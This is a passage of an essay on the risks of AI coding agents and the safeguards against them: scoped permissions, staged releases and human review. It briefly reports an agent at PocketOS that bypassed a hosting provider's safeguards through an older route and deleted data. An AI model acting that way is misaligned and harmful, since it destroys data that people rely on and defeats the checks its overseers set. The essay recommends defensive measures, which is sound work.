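Security problems can do permanent harm before anyone notices. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which Copilot added a database query to a Microsoft tool. The query inserted a user-supplied name directly into the command, so a malicious user could have run their own commands. The flaw remained for several weeks. The researchers don't report that anyone exploited it, but fixing it would not have recovered any stolen data.

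### Newer models improve quickly

Evidence about agents goes out of date within months. The agents in the 1.62 comparison are at least a year and a half old, and on SWE-CI, newer models always beat older ones from the same company. A review rule based on the failures of 2025 could keep people checking work that no longer needs it, leaving them less time for the changes that do.

This is a good reason to test each new model and revise the limits, but a weaker reason to drop them in advance. Most of the measured progress is on tasks with quick, clear feedback, and even the best agent in FeatureArc completed only about half of the features. No field study has yet repeated the comparison with the models of late 2026.

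Some failures also come from missing information. A more capable agent might ask whether anything outside the repository reads the prices, which would help, but it couldn't discover the accountant's script by reading the code more carefully.

As agents improve, people may also trust them with more. If a new model makes half as many mistakes but its owner gives it access to live data for the first time, the worst possible outcome becomes more serious.

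### Permissions, staged release and review

The simplest precaution is to deny an agent permission to take irreversible actions unless its task needs them. A token that worked only on one test database and expired after a day would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible. Grigorev now lets the agent write Terraform plans, but he reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

The location of the restriction also matters. Railway's documentation describes a command for deleting files that will not run for an AI agent and requires a person. This is useful, but the agent at PocketOS had bypassed Railway's safeguards by using an older route. A delay built into the service itself protects the data whichever route an agent uses.

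Requiring approval for every step is a weak safeguard. People monitor automation less closely when they are busy, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often. They also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been monitoring it differently. People are more likely to read each request if a company requires approval only for deletions, changes to stored data and new access rights.

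A staged release gives a change to a few users or machines first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. For `price`, the company could run the old and new versions side by side and compare the invoices, the card payments and the accountant's import before switching over. It should keep the old version available for at least one full monthly accounting cycle, since some errors will appear only when somebody closes the books.

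The length of each stage limits what it can reveal. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week, so even a week of limited use could catch many ordinary faults. It would probably have missed Microsoft's bug, which only a particular load triggered. It also can't show that a bare number will make next month's work on yen harder, because nothing fails until that work begins.

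Design choices still need human review, or an agent that has shown it can make them well. Reviewers can't read every change closely, but a high number of commits before a merge is a useful warning sign. Within a repository, a merge that had taken ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Changes to stored data, published interfaces and security deserve attention even when they are short and went smoothly.

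For those changes, a reviewer adds most by asking about things the tests can't check, such as who outside the repository uses the code and what the company plans to do next. The agent can help by listing the effects it expects and the ones it couldn't rule out, but the reviewer has to check that list against other knowledge. Amazon says that in one outage on its shopping site, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. No AI-written code was involved, and a person was in charge throughout.
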